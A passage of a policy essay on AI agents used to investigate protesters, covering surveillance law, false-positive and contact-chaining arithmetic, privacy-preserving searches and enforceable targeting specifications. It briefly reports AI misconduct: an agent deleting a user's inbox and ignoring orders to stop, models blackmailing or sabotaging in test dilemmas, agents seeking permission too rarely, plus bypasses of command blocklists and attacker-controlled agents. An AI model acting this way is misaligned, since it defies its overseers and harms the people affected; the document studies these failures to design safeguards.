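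Writing for the ACLU, Shamsi (2025) argued in *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* that "terrorism" and "political violence" are "slippery and fraught categories" that officials can interpret to suit their politics. Civil-liberties groups across the political spectrum have since denounced NSPM-7, according to Talking Points Memo's *Civil Liberties Groups From Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump’s NSPM-7* (2026). A year after the memorandum was signed, Jindia and Benavidez (2026) concluded in *Enemies of the State* that it had given the government no new powers but had set no standards for how to apply it. They object that prosecutors now treat acts such as texting among friends or sharing reading material about constitutional rights as evidence of terrorism.

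Melinda Haas, in an article that Techdirt republished, called the memorandum the "legal engine" behind terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters. The memorandum creates no new powers, so her description is plausible only if existing powers were already broad enough, which they were, at least for opening FBI assessments.

### What a supplier's terms can limit

An agency that uses a commercial model also depends on its supplier, which may set its own limits. Anthropic set such limits in its contracts with the Pentagon and lost the work.

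Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that national security agencies used the company's Claude models extensively, including for intelligence analysis. The company did not permit two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions, and in March the Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems as a supply chain risk.

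Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But Amodei pointed out that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and he argued that the law has not caught up. Anthropic's exception matters mainly for this kind of surveillance, in which each step is lawful, because "any lawful use" already excludes illegal surveillance.

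The Pentagon also had an objection that did not depend on surveillance. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military can't rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This argument has some merit, because an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters. It is less convincing as a reason to call the company a security risk, since the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier.

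The courts split over the designation. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind the government's actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). In September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader law.

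Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's reasoning. The law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter and that, even without a remote switch, the company could change Claude's behavior by training each new version. The Pentagon had also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Under this ruling, the means a supplier might use to enforce a limit are grounds for excluding the supplier. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full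 court to grant one.

Even if Anthropic wins, its terms would do little to control whom an agent investigates. A supplier can train its model to refuse certain requests, or stop selling it. But Anthropic described its exceptions as covering broad areas of use, not operational decisions, so they do not determine which protester's account an agent may open. An agency that investigates 300 protesters could argue that this is not mass surveillance. A supplier can also loosen its terms, as Anthropic had already done with other terms for national security customers.

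The operator can avoid a supplier's supervision by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. One study in the review by Palmieri and colleagues recommends this for police, because queries to a commercial service reveal an investigation to an outside company. Running the model in-house is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it also removes an outsider who might notice if the agency searched for protesters.

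### Predicates that a machine can write

If neither the operator nor the supplier sets a narrow limit, the remaining protection is the requirement that an investigation have a predicate. Some critics of automated surveillance fear that AI can draft a formally adequate predicate for almost anybody. The data for this exists. The digital-rights group EFF describes how AI can combine government data with scraped posts, purchased records and the output of local police devices to infer a person's religion or medical conditions.

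An agent could use the bulletins' wording to make an ordinary opponent of a building project sound like a threat. For example, a woman might photograph the site of a planned data center, complain online about her electricity bill and speak against the project at a town hall. The agent could truthfully write that she had conducted observation of a critical facility, expressed a grievance that analysts associate with a growing threat, and attended a meeting of interest to a fusion center. Each statement would have an official source.

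Such material accumulates quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the substation agent checks every account for 40 facts that might look suspicious, and each is true of 5 percent of innocent people, independently of the others. The chance that an innocent protester matches none of them is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13 percent.

| Suspicious-looking facts required | Share of innocent protesters who have them | Number in a movement of 20,000 |
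|---|---|---|
| At least one | 87% | 17,400 |
| At least two | 60% | 12,000 |
| At least three | 32% | 6,500 |

In reality, such facts would not be independent. People who go to meetings also take photographs and share maps, so the matches would be concentrated among the movement's most active members.

The argument is strongest, however, where a rule accepts any reason that sounds relevant. If a rule instead requires that a person has announced an intention to damage a substation, the agent cannot truthfully write that someone who never did so meets it, however many records it reads. Software can also check that a quoted post exists, which makes a false predicate that quotes a nonexistent post easier to catch than it was when an FBI agent typed the quotation from memory.

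The agent may quote a person accurately and still mislead, by reading a joke as a plan or leaving out the next post, in which the writer says that nobody should get hurt. William Sullivan described similar omissions in the FBI's reports on communist infiltration. It would be harder to write a predicate against an innocent person if it had to include the strongest evidence against suspicion.

Investigators didn't need AI to write empty predicates either, as the FBI's Sacramento office showed with its standard paragraph. But AI increases the burden on the person who approves them. At ten minutes each, a supervisor would need 2,900 hours to read predicates for the 17,400 protesters with at least one suspicious-looking fact. That is more than a year of full-time work, and the agent could produce the next batch in much less time.

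No published study appears to have measured how persuasive machine-written predicates are. An agency could test this by having its agent write predicates for randomly chosen accounts and mixing them with predicates for accounts the agent proposes to investigate. If experienced reviewers approve both at the same rate, the predicates don't help them decide whom to suspect.

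## Mathematical models of searching for some people while protecting others

In the substation case, only one account holder in 20,000 is a plotter, so even an agent that rarely makes mistakes would flag mostly innocent people. Following the contacts of known plotters narrows the search at first but soon reaches much of the population. Computer scientists have designed searches that limit what an agency learns or reveals about people it isn't looking for.

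### Why most flags fall on innocent people

Suppose the agent scores each of the 1,000,000 accounts by how closely its posts resemble preparation for arson, and flags every account above a threshold. It flags 90 percent of the 50 plotters and 1 percent of the other 999,950 people. That is 45 plotters and about 10,000 others, so only about one in 223 flagged people is a plotter.

The 1 percent average can also hide which innocent people are wrongly flagged. Protesters write about substations and stopping the line, so the agent might wrongly flag 10 percent of them and 1 percent of other people. The movement's members hold 2 percent of the accounts but would receive about 2,000 wrong flags, or 17 percent of the total.

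The agency can raise the threshold. The table shows the effect, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, positioned to match the rates just given.

| Share of uninvolved people flagged | Plotters flagged, of 50 | Protesters flagged | Uninvolved people flagged | Protesters' share of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 5,500 | 49,000 | 10% |
| 1% | 45 | 2,000 | 9,800 | 17% |
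| 0.1% | 35 | 410 | 980 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 75 | 98 | 43% |
| 0.001% | 13 | 13 | 10 | 57% |

Raising the threshold so that it flags 0.01 percent of uninvolved people instead of 1 percent cuts the wrong flags from about 11,800 to 173, but the agent then misses more than half of the plotters. Protesters also make up a larger share of the wrong flags, because the uninvolved people who still score above the threshold are those who sound most like plotters. An agency could therefore truthfully report far fewer wrong flags while a growing share of them were on protesters. The exact numbers depend on the bell curves, but the pattern will hold as long as protesters' share of uninvolved people rises with the score.

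The flags are still useful for deciding where to look next, since the 1 percent threshold reduces a million accounts to about 12,000 and keeps 45 of the 50 plotters. But an operator that accepted a flag as the predicate for a full inquiry would investigate hundreds of innocent people for each plotter. A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates but erred independently, about 40 plotters and 300 innocent people would remain, 200 of them protesters. A second model that scored the same angry posts would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

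### How fast contacts multiply

An agent can instead start from known suspects. Suppose it has identified all 50 plotters and every account has 100 contacts. Searching the plotters' contacts reaches up to 50 × 100 = 5,000 people. Searching those people's contacts reaches up to 5,000 × 100 = 500,000, or half of all the accounts.

These are upper limits because contacts overlap. Two plotters who know each other probably share friends, and the multiplication counts each shared friend twice. Even if people chose their contacts at random, 500,000 links would lead to only about 393,000 different accounts. If the agent had already reached 60 of each person's 100 contacts, the second step would add 200,000 people. However, if most of the plotters' contacts belong to the movement, the search will reach a larger share of the 20,000 protesters, even though it reaches fewer people in total.

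Hubs, accounts or numbers with very many contacts, have the opposite effect. Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013) reported that only one pair of volunteers in a study of phone records had called each other, but that a single shared number, T-Mobile's voicemail system, linked 17.5 percent of participants in two steps. In the substation case, the movement's announcement account would be a hub.

Researchers at Stanford later used records from more than 800 volunteers to estimate how many people the NSA could reach from one suspect's phone. Two steps led to roughly 25,000 people, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). The researchers had first removed national hubs, as Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) explains. They also estimated that the three-step rule, in force until 2013, had given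 analysts legal access to the phone records of most Americans.

The government's figures for a later, two-step program are also large. In 2018 NSA had 11 targets and received about 434 million call records, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities*. That total exaggerates the number of people affected because it counts every call, and sometimes both sides of a call. According to a statement in a report by the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the records concerned more than 19 million different phone numbers, and most of these were probably second-step contacts.

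A limit on steps therefore matters more than a modest cut in the number of suspects. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* (Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such limits using a month of records from a real network of 1.4 million phone users. If an agency monitored 0.01 percent of the phones, or about 140, a three-step rule would expose 86.6 percent of all communications on the network and a two-step rule 18.6 percent. These figures are for phones chosen at random. Suspects who knew one another would share more contacts, so a real investigation might expose less.

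A limit on how far to trace contacts loses some leads, but distant contacts may not be worth much. *Tracing and testing multiple generations of contacts to COVID-19 cases* modeled infection tracing and found that most of the benefit usually came within three steps. Contacts presumably lose their value sooner in a criminal investigation, because most people who know a plotter have no part in the plot, whereas infections spread through contact.

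### A search that protects innocent people's contacts

*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) asks how an agency could use people's contacts to find its targets without revealing much about the contacts of innocent people. In the model, everyone in a network belongs to either a targeted or a protected group. The agency can see who is in contact with whom but not who belongs to which group. To find out, it has to carry out a resource-intensive check, such as surveillance or a background investigation, and it can do only a limited number of these. It starts with one known target and produces a list of the targets it finds.

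Such a list can reveal information about people who are not on it. Suppose the police arrest a cell of plotters and then a man who had no direct contact with any of them. Anyone who knows that the police look for shared contacts can infer that somebody connects the man to the cell. If only one woman belongs to both social circles, the arrest reveals something about her friendships even though the police never named her.

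*Differential privacy* is a mathematical standard that limits this kind of leak. It compares two versions of the data that differ only in one person's information, and requires every possible result to be almost equally likely under both. For a randomized search A, two such networks G and G′, and any set S of possible results, the requirement is:

Pr[A(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(G′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and Kearns and colleagues call e^ε the "risk multiplier". If ε is 0.05, the multiplier is about 1.05, so a result that has a 10 percent chance without the woman's true contacts has at most about a 10.5 percent chance with them.

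Ordinary differential privacy would also protect the targets' contacts, making the targets much harder to find. Kearns and colleagues therefore define *protected differential privacy*, which compares only networks that have the same targets and the same protected people and differ in the contacts of one protected person. It does not hide links between two targets or which group anyone belongs to.

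In the substation case, their algorithm would work like this:

1. The agent starts with a known plotter and checks that person's contacts, beginning with whoever has the most direct links to known plotters. Whenever it confirms another plotter, it adds that plotter's contacts to the queue. It stops when it has checked every contact of every known plotter, and by then it has found the whole connected cell.
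2. To find a separate cell, the agent counts how many contacts each unchecked person shares with the known plotters. It adds a random number to each count, ranks people by the result, and checks them from the top until it finds a plotter.
3. It returns to the first step with the new plotter, and repeats the process until it has found a set number of cells.

The first step needs no noise because links between plotters alone determine which plotters it finds. It also follows only the contacts of confirmed plotters, so it checks at most 5,000 people in the substation case, whereas two steps of ordinary contact chaining could reach 500,000.

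The second step needs noise because a protected person's friendships can affect the ranking. If the woman in the example knows both the man and a member of the first cell, she raises his count by one. No protected person can change a target's count of shared contacts by more than one, so this measure has a *sensitivity* of 1. The algorithm draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked and centered on zero. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, so stronger protection (a smaller ε) requires more noise.

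Each search for a new cell after the first uses up ε of the protection, so the total for k cells is (k − 1) × ε. With noise of scale 20, ε is 1/20, so finding four cells gives a total of 0.15 and a risk multiplier of about 1.16. Kearns and colleagues also describe a version that can stop after too many unsuccessful checks. It uses noise four times as large for the same ε, partly because stopping could itself leak information.

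The researchers tested the search on a network of 956,043 scientific authors, linked by joint papers, and one of 235,710 film actors, linked by shared films. Neither network contained real targets, so they created some by simulating an infection that spread between contacts and then making some of the infected people immune. They compared the search with and without noise, and reported only the film network in detail because the results for the scientific network were similar.

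How much the noise slowed the search depended on how the targets were grouped. When most belonged to one large cell, the noisy search found almost as many targets as the search without noise for the same number of checks, with a risk multiplier of about 1.17. When there were several fairly large cells, it fell further behind because it used more checks to look for the next cell. When all the cells were small, both searches found few targets. The risk multiplier stayed below 2 in all of these cases.

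The method would probably be worse at finding plotters than these tests suggest. Kearns and colleagues generated the targets so that separate cells would lie close together in the network, which makes shared contacts a good clue, and actors also share many contacts. If members of two arson cells had only three contacts in common, noise with a typical size of 20 would hide the connection almost completely.

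### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers what other people can learn from the list of targets. The agency still sees the whole network, and the guarantee does not limit how many innocent people it checks. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that an agency would protect people perfectly, under their definition, by checking everyone and ignoring the network, because the list would then reveal nothing about anybody's contacts. They rule this out as too expensive and possibly indefensible. The objection about expense is much weaker for an investigative agent that costs only a few dollars per person.

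The model also assumes that nobody outside the agency notices the checks. If an investigator calls a protester's employer and finds nothing, the protester will not be on the list, but the employer will know about the inquiry.

The check must also be accurate. Suppose it wrongly identifies 1 percent of innocent people as plotters, and each person has 100 contacts whom the agent has not yet checked. Each false positive leads to 100 more checks and, on average, one more false positive, so the errors keep the search going after it has run out of real plotters. At a 2 percent error rate, the number of new false positives doubles at every step. Overlap between people's contacts slows this growth, but the operator still needs to limit the number of steps.

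The model's most important assumption for target drift is that someone has defined the two groups correctly before the search begins. If the operator adds "organizers of opposition to the power line" to the targeted group, links between organizers lose their protection. Starting from one organizer, the first step of the algorithm can then find every other organizer connected through those links, without adding to the privacy loss ε. The theorem still holds, because it protects only the people who remain in the protected group, and the model does not stop the operator from moving people out of that group.

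### Encrypted searches under a warrant

Cryptography can keep innocent people's records from investigators. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) improved a method introduced in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum). Their example was a bank robbery investigation in which the FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near any of three banks when it was robbed. Only one phone had been at all the relevant places and times, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers, but the FBI had also obtained the numbers of all the other phones, which belonged to innocent people.

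Suppose somebody has cut the fences at three substations on different nights, and a warrant covers any phone that was near all three. Phone companies supply one encrypted list for each night. Three agencies have to work together to search the lists, ideally one from each branch of government:

1. The companies encrypt every phone number, m, under the keys of all three agencies. They use a method called ElGamal, which adds fresh randomness each time, so the same phone looks different on each list.
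2. The first agency removes its ElGamal layer from every entry and adds a layer of another kind, Pohlig-Hellman encryption, by raising the entry to a secret power a. The second and third agencies do the same with their own secret powers, b and c.
3. Every entry has now become m^(a×b×c), where the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number. The same phone now gives the same value on all three lists, but nobody can turn that value back into a phone number without all three secret powers.
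4. The agencies count the values that appear on all three lists. If there are only one or two, each agency reverses its power for those entries, and together they reveal the phone numbers. If there are many more than expected, any one agency can delete its key, which stops the others from reading any of the numbers.

The order of the agencies does not matter because (m^a)^b equals (m^b)^a. The improved program processed 150,000 entries in 10.5 minutes, compared with almost two hours for the original, so the protection would hardly delay an investigation.

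Segal and colleagues also designed an encrypted form of contact chaining. The warrant specifies a starting phone, a maximum number of steps from it and a maximum number of contacts per phone. If a phone has more contacts than the maximum, the search includes it but does not continue through it. For example, if a suspect orders from a popular pizza place, the search includes the restaurant but not its other customers. A search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took less than two minutes. The agencies can then compare the encrypted list with others, such as the phones near a crime, and decrypt only the numbers that appear on all of them.

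The hub limit would keep an agent from reaching the whole movement through its announcement account, but the limit does not apply to the starting point, so it would not help if the warrant named that account. The method also fails if all the agencies collude, or if a phone company secretly helps one of them. It would work just as well for a badly chosen warrant. If the movement had held rallies at all three substations on the nights in question, hundreds of protesters' phones would appear on every list. One agency could still refuse to decrypt them, but only if someone there recognized the problem.

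*SEEK* (Ghosh and Maniatakos, 2026) goes further and lets the investigator learn only whether a keyword appears in a person's encrypted messages, not where or how often it appears or what else the messages contain. Searching one week's messages took 1.92 seconds of computing while the two sides were connected. The investigator and the messaging company each hold one part of the recipient's decryption key, so together they could read everything.

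Yes-or-no answers can still reveal information if an investigator runs enough searches. Ghosh and Maniatakos consider exhaustive guessing impractical, but they leave legal approval, audit records and limits on the number of searches to outside controls. Their design also hides the keyword from the company. This keeps the investigation secret, but the company could not object to a search for "march" or "petition". In the contact-chaining method, by contrast, the phone companies see the warrant and know which of their customers' numbers they have supplied.

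A search that revealed only guilty people could still be unfair. In 1984 Justice William Brennan imagined a device that could instantly detect whether a person was carrying cocaine, and asked whether the police would use it "randomly or selectively". *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that courts should consider such searches reasonable only if the authorities conduct them evenhandedly. For example, if an agency ran a perfect search for arsonists only on opponents of the power line, it would expose no innocent protesters but would miss any arsonist who supported the line.

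## Writing targeting criteria that an agent can be held to

Encryption and contact limits can restrict what an agency learns from a search, but someone still has to specify whom the search should target. The authorization contract in Zhang and colleagues' tests had three parts. That is enough for a task like tidying an inbox, but an investigative agent chooses which people to investigate, so its specification needs more fields.

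### A specification for the substation case

| Field | Text for the substation case | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find people who are preparing to damage an electricity substation. "None found after these searches" is a complete answer. | The CIA widened Operation CHAOS after finding nothing. |
| Conduct sought | Planning to damage a substation, or recruiting or helping others to do so. | FBI field offices used newspaper subscriptions to give "subversive" a meaning. |
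| Facts that count as a predicate | The person's own words announcing an intention to damage a substation, asking for or offering help with it, or admitting an attempt; or a witness's signed report of such words or acts. The record must quote them. | The FBI's Sacramento office justified every case with the same paragraph. |
| Facts that never count alone | Marching, petitioning, criticizing the grid company, political or religious views, photographing or mapping the grid, buying fuel, knowing or following a suspect. No combination of these counts either. | Philadelphia police analysts listed complaints about utility bills among the signs of a growing threat. |
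| Sources and methods | Only those listed for the level of evidence reached. | FBI staff can do much of their searching before any rule requires a supervisor. |
| Contact limit | One step from a subject at level 2, and only to the public exchanges between the two people. | The FBI suspected a church-backed conference because of a veterans' group that it also merely suspected. |
| Expiry | Each level has its own limit, and the whole specification lapses after 180 days. | The FBI investigated the NAACP for at least 25 years. |
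| Changes | A named official signs every change and an outside approver countersigns it. The agent can propose changes but cannot make them. | Hoover kept a list that the attorney general had abolished, under a new name. |

The list of facts that count matters more than the list of forbidden reasons. A fact missing from the first list does not count, even if nobody thought to forbid it, so the second list can be incomplete without doing much harm. If an operator wrote only the second list, an agent searching for a reason to open an account would find one that the list missed. Evidence from computer security suggests that such lists are easy to get around. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study in which a language model looked for ways past 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands. Between 69 and 98.6 percent of the lists proved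 vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

The methods depend on how much is already on record:

| Level | What must be on record | What the agent may do | Who approves | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about any person | Search public posts for approved phrases and read the matches with the authors' names hidden | The named official approves the phrases | 90 days |
| 1 | One fact that counts | Read that person's public posts from the past 90 days | The checking program | 14 days |
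| 2 | A second fact that counts, or one that gives a place, date or means | Search government records; read the person's public exchanges with direct contacts | A supervisor | 30 days, renewable only on a new fact |
| 3 | Facts that reasonably indicate a planned attack | Hand the file to human investigators and stop | A supervisor | None for the agent |

Level 0 exists because a rule against reading anything without a predicate would stop the agent from finding one. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the same fault in software rules that a language model produced from a company's written policy. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users.

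Level 0 is also the weakest part of the design, because the agent reads protesters' posts without suspecting anyone. In 2009, the surveillance court treated automated comparisons of this kind as access. Hiding names offers limited protection, since Lermen and colleagues' agent could identify the people behind anonymized profiles for a few dollars each. The software therefore gives every post a fresh code, so the agent cannot gather one author's posts and work out who wrote them. A stricter operator could drop level 0 and wait for tips, but would then miss plotters whom nobody reports.

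### Three people under the specification

Suppose the agent searches for phrases and finds a plotter and a protester who posts angry slogans. Later, when it reads the plotter's exchanges at level 2, it finds another protester, who is the plotter's cousin.

| | Plotter | Angry protester | Plotter's cousin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | "Need two people for Mill Road substation on the 14th. Bring fuel, leave phones at home." | "Someone should pull the plug on this thing. We will stop this line whatever it takes." | Public messages to the plotter about a birthday and Saturday's march |
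| Test | Asks for help with damaging a substation: yes. Gives a place and date: yes. | Announces damage to a substation: no. Asks for or offers help: no. | Facts that count: none. Being related to a suspect and marching never count alone. |
| Decision | Open the account and ask a supervisor for level 2 | Do not open the account | Do not open the account |
| Strongest evidence against suspicion | No earlier post mentions violence | Not needed | Not needed |
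| Name in the record | Yes | No, only the post's code | No, only "contact 7" |
| Also in the record | The quoted post, the approver, the expiry date and the version of the specification | The two answers and the version of the specification | The reason for refusal and the version of the specification |

If the cousin had replied "I can drive", he would have offered help, and the agent could have opened his account because of his own words.

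### A case the specification decides badly

Another man is planning an attack alone. He asks in a forum for electrical hobbyists how long a utility takes to replace a large transformer, posts a photograph of a substation fence at night, and mentions on a camping page that he has bought four fuel cans. He never writes about his plan. None of his posts contains a fact that counts under the specification, and the agent cannot tell that one person wrote all three because each post carries a different code. He therefore falls outside the specification, although a detective who saw the three posts together would want to know more about him.

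If any three weak facts together counted as a predicate, the agent would open some 6,500 protesters' accounts to find one man, by the earlier calculation with 40 suspicious-looking facts. The agent would also have to link each author's posts, which means building profiles of people before suspecting them.

A smaller fix would let the named official authorize level 1 for one person at a time, with written reasons, up to ten times a month. If a forum member reports the man's questions, the official can authorize level 1 for him. The specification will still miss some people like him, because this relies on somebody noticing them.

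### Checking each search before it runs

Putting the specification in the agent's instructions is not enough. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. In the customer-service systems that *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines, the tools accept any correctly formatted request. If the model mistakenly cancels a non-refundable ticket, the cancellation goes through without an error. NSA's search tool likewise accepted telephone numbers that nobody had approved.

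A separate program therefore has to stand between the agent and the data. In the substation case, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes a search and states the subject, the method and the fact it relies on.
2. The program checks that the quoted post exists, that the subject's account published it, that the method belongs to the level reached, and that any required approval is on file and still valid.
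3. If everything is in order, the program issues a permission for that search only.
4. The database answers only requests that carry a valid permission.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Its permissions, called tokens, specify the action, the resource, the declared purpose, the agent, the session, the lifetime and the number of calls. A gateway verifies the token before forwarding a request, and a token issued for one purpose does not work for another. For example, a token to read the plotter's posts would not give access to his cousin's account, and it would stop working after 14 days even if no one cancelled it.

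The agent must have no other way into the database and no means of editing the specification. If several agents share the work, they also need a common count of steps. Otherwise one agent could pass the cousin's name to a second, which would treat him as a new starting point. The FORGE system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) could enforce such a limit because it allows rules that follow a chain of events of any length, including across several agents.

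### Results from current policy systems

Researchers have tested these programs mainly on office and customer-service tasks. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a policy language from Google in which each permission can depend on what the agent has already done and found. In its notation, the central rule for the substation agent would look roughly like this:

`search_posts@found . open_account(author=PREDICATE(has_predicate))*`

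The agent first searches posts, and the software stores the results under the name "found". The dot means "and then", and the star allows any number of repetitions. The function has_predicate checks whether the author wrote one of the stored posts and whether that post contains a fact that counts. A plain list of permitted tools could allow or forbid opening accounts, but it could not make the permission depend on the search results.

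To test Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and checked whether the policy still permitted any series of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out the attack in 93 to 95 percent of 949 combinations of short tasks and attacks, compared with 83 to 87 percent for a list of permitted tools. On longer tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien's policies ruled out 65 percent and the tool list 32 percent. With Sapien's policies, agents completed only one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks than they did without a policy.

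Sapien writes a new policy for each task from the user's request, and Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a wide policy. "Find people preparing attacks" is a vague request, so an agency that let software derive the limits from that mission would leave the agent nearly as free as it was without them.

Yu and colleagues start from a written policy document, which is closer to what an agency would have. They tested their rules on simulated airline and retail customer service. The share of the airline agent's changes to bookings and other records that violated the policy fell from 66.3 percent without the rules to 2.6 percent with them. The retail rate fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The airline agent took 119 compliant actions without the rules and 113 with them, so the rules did not lower its violation rate by stopping it from acting altogether.

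Rules converted from text still needed checking. Yu and colleagues' software had to repair or reject 37 percent of the draft airline rules and 13 percent of the retail ones because they could not work as written. Some faults appeared only when the researchers replayed the rules over records of earlier runs. One rule drafted during development would have blocked 95.9 percent of the actions it governed in successful runs. An agency could replay its own specification over closed cases before letting an agent use it.

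These results probably overstate how well such systems would work for investigations, because many of them stop attacks by refusing any target that the user did not name. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. This blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. *AgentCap* similarly rejects protected values that come solely from untrusted content. An investigative agent gets nearly all its subjects from untrusted content, because its job is to find people whom the operator cannot name. Its specification therefore has to accept names that come from posts, so somebody could make a protester a target by posting a threat from a fake account in the protester's name.

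### What code can check and what needs judgment

| Code can check | A model or a person has to judge |
|---|---|
| Whether the quoted post exists and which account published it | Whether the words are a threat, a joke or a quotation |
| Whether the post falls within the permitted dates | Whether the writer means to act or wants somebody else to |
| Whether the right official approved the step | Whether the official's reasons are good |
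| How many steps separate two people | Whether two people are discussing the same plan |
| Whether a permission has expired | Whether a new fact justifies renewing it |

Even the plotter's post takes judgment to recognize, because he asks for fuel without mentioning fire. A list of banned words would miss his post, and it would also flag a firefighter for writing about fire.

One way to limit the judgment is to split it into narrow questions. *ActGov* (2026) uses the model only to extract facts in a fixed set of categories and leaves the decision to written rules. For a post about a substation, the questions might be whether the author describes their own future action, whether the action would damage a substation, and whether they ask for or offer help. A reviewer can then see which answer was wrong, which is harder with a single "threat" score. But *ToolGuardian* (2026) cautions that a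 rule can give consistent answers and still be wrong or incomplete. In its tests, models made worse decisions without explicit guidance, even when they had the same facts.

A model's answers to such questions can also vary. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by their effects, so that a user's rules could apply to them. When it classified ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different labels on different runs for what the tool did. Under a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have covered. Sending the low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11 percent. The substation agent should therefore ask the model each question several times and send conflicting answers to a person, but this will not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

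Mistakes of judgment matter more in the substation case than in Sapien, which also lets a model answer yes-or-no questions. In Sapien, a yes only lets through an action that already meets the policy's other conditions, such as an email to one named recipient, while here it determines whether the agent may open a person's account. If the model misreads 1 percent of the protesters, the agent will open 200 accounts by mistake, each with a valid permission. A budget of 25 new accounts a week, with a supervisor reading the posts behind them before the agent can open more, would give the supervisor a chance to notice the misreading before most of the 200 accounts are open.

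### Fixed rules and trained judgment

An operator could instead rely on a model that has learned to respect limits. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) provides some evidence for this approach. It reports tests of older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well reduced its misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the behavior was right, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

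A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and also improved the model's behavior on a broader audit. Training on cases close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

This suggests explaining each field to an investigative agent as well as giving it examples of accounts to open or leave alone. An agent that has learned why marching does not count might also leave alone people who display a banner, even though the specification does not mention banners. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which written description of their intended behavior they had studied first. An agent trained on loosely written criteria might therefore learn to apply them loosely, even from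 good examples.

But neither experiment involved choosing whom to investigate, and there are reasons not to rely on training alone. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could, so the reason an agent gives for opening an account may leave out what influenced the decision. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that when models act, they ask for permission less often than their own judgments suggest they should.

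Because fixed rules fail in cases their authors did not foresee, and trained judgment fails in ways that are hard to predict, the substation agent should open an account only if both the rules and its own judgment allow it. The checking program can stop the agent when faulty reasoning leads it to attempt a search the rules forbid. The agent can decline a search that the rules technically permit but that makes no sense, such as one based on a line from a play. This arrangement makes missed plotters more likely, because either safeguard can refuse by mistake.

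### Agents that refuse illegal orders

A well-trained agent might also refuse its operator. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to take illegal actions for the people they serve. Unlike a human official, who may face prosecution or a lawsuit for breaking the law, an AI agent faces neither, so if it is merely loyal, its only reason to obey the law is to keep its superiors out of trouble. The paper calls such agents "AI henchmen". It adds that anyone who wants to abuse power has so far needed many people to cooperate, some of whom may refuse, and that replacing these people with obedient software removes a safeguard.

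O'Keefe and colleagues would bar agents from certain government roles if they do not reliably follow the law. They think programmers no longer need to translate laws into code, as older proposals of this kind required, because current models can already read and reason about legal texts with some reliability.

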